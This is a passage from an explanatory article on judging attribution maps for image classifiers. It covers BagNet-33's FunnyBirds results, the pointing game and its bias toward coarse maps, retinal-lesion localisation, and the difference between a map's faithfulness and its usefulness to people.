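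On this test of 24 combinations of network and method, RISE on a vision transformer reached a correlation of 0.58, higher than BagNet-33's. But training the same network twice changed the correlation by up to 0.06, so a gap of this size is only weak evidence that one combination is better than the other.

The other FunnyBirds tests favour BagNet-33 more clearly. When the program kept only the parts that BagNet-33's map marked as important, the prediction stayed the same in 98% of images. When it removed those parts, the prediction changed in 91%. Another test used two wrong species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. Each species' map should give more weight to the pair that species shares with the bird than the other species' map does. BagNet-33's maps did so 99% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

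BagNet-33 had the highest average over the three groups of tests, at 0.90, and the next best was 0.86. Hesse and colleagues suggest that BagNet does well because it processes pixels more independently, which suits an attribution map, but they doubt that any single score is enough to compare methods. The rendered birds are also much simpler than photographs. BagNet-33 classified all of the test birds correctly, so its lead here did not come with any loss of accuracy.

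### Agreement with object outlines

Localisation tests check whether a map's bright area falls on the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the right class, even if the map doesn't cover the whole object. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a later version that measures the share of the map's total value inside the object's box.

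Localisation tests compare the map with an outline that a person drew, not with the network's calculation. If a BagNet recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, a faithful map is brightest on the fingers, and it counts as a miss when they lie outside the box around the fish. A map that traced the fish would count as a hit but mislead the user about what the network used. A low localisation score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the network relies on something other than the labelled object.

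A map's coarseness can also affect its score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined a common rule that counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest value lies on the object. Coarse maps have hundreds or thousands of these tied pixels, while a pixel-level map usually has a single highest pixel. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole regions. A BagNet map drawn as 8-by-8-pixel cells would typically have 64 tied pixels, so a fair comparison would first average all maps over cells of the same size.

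In a localisation test of BagNets from the 2025 retinal studies, about 95% of the highlighted windows contained a lesion that an ophthalmologist had marked. This figure measures agreement with doctors. It also suggests that the network used the lesions, but only because the network makes its prediction by averaging the values shown in the map. The same figure for a post-hoc map would be weaker evidence that the network used the lesions.

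### Usefulness to people

People cannot judge a map's faithfulness by looking at it. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues warn in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) that a convincing map may highlight pixels that do not drive the prediction. They studied networks that label image regions and found a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that visual inspection does not reveal.

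A map's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness, and measuring usefulness requires an experiment with people. An unfaithful map could help a doctor by marking a lesion that the classifier had ignored. According to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), researchers had assessed most attribution methods only through substitutes for these experiments, such as the pointing game.

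A faithful map can still be of little use to a clinician. The dense BagNet's retinal maps added up to its predictions as exactly as the sparse BagNet's did, but were too cluttered to read easily.
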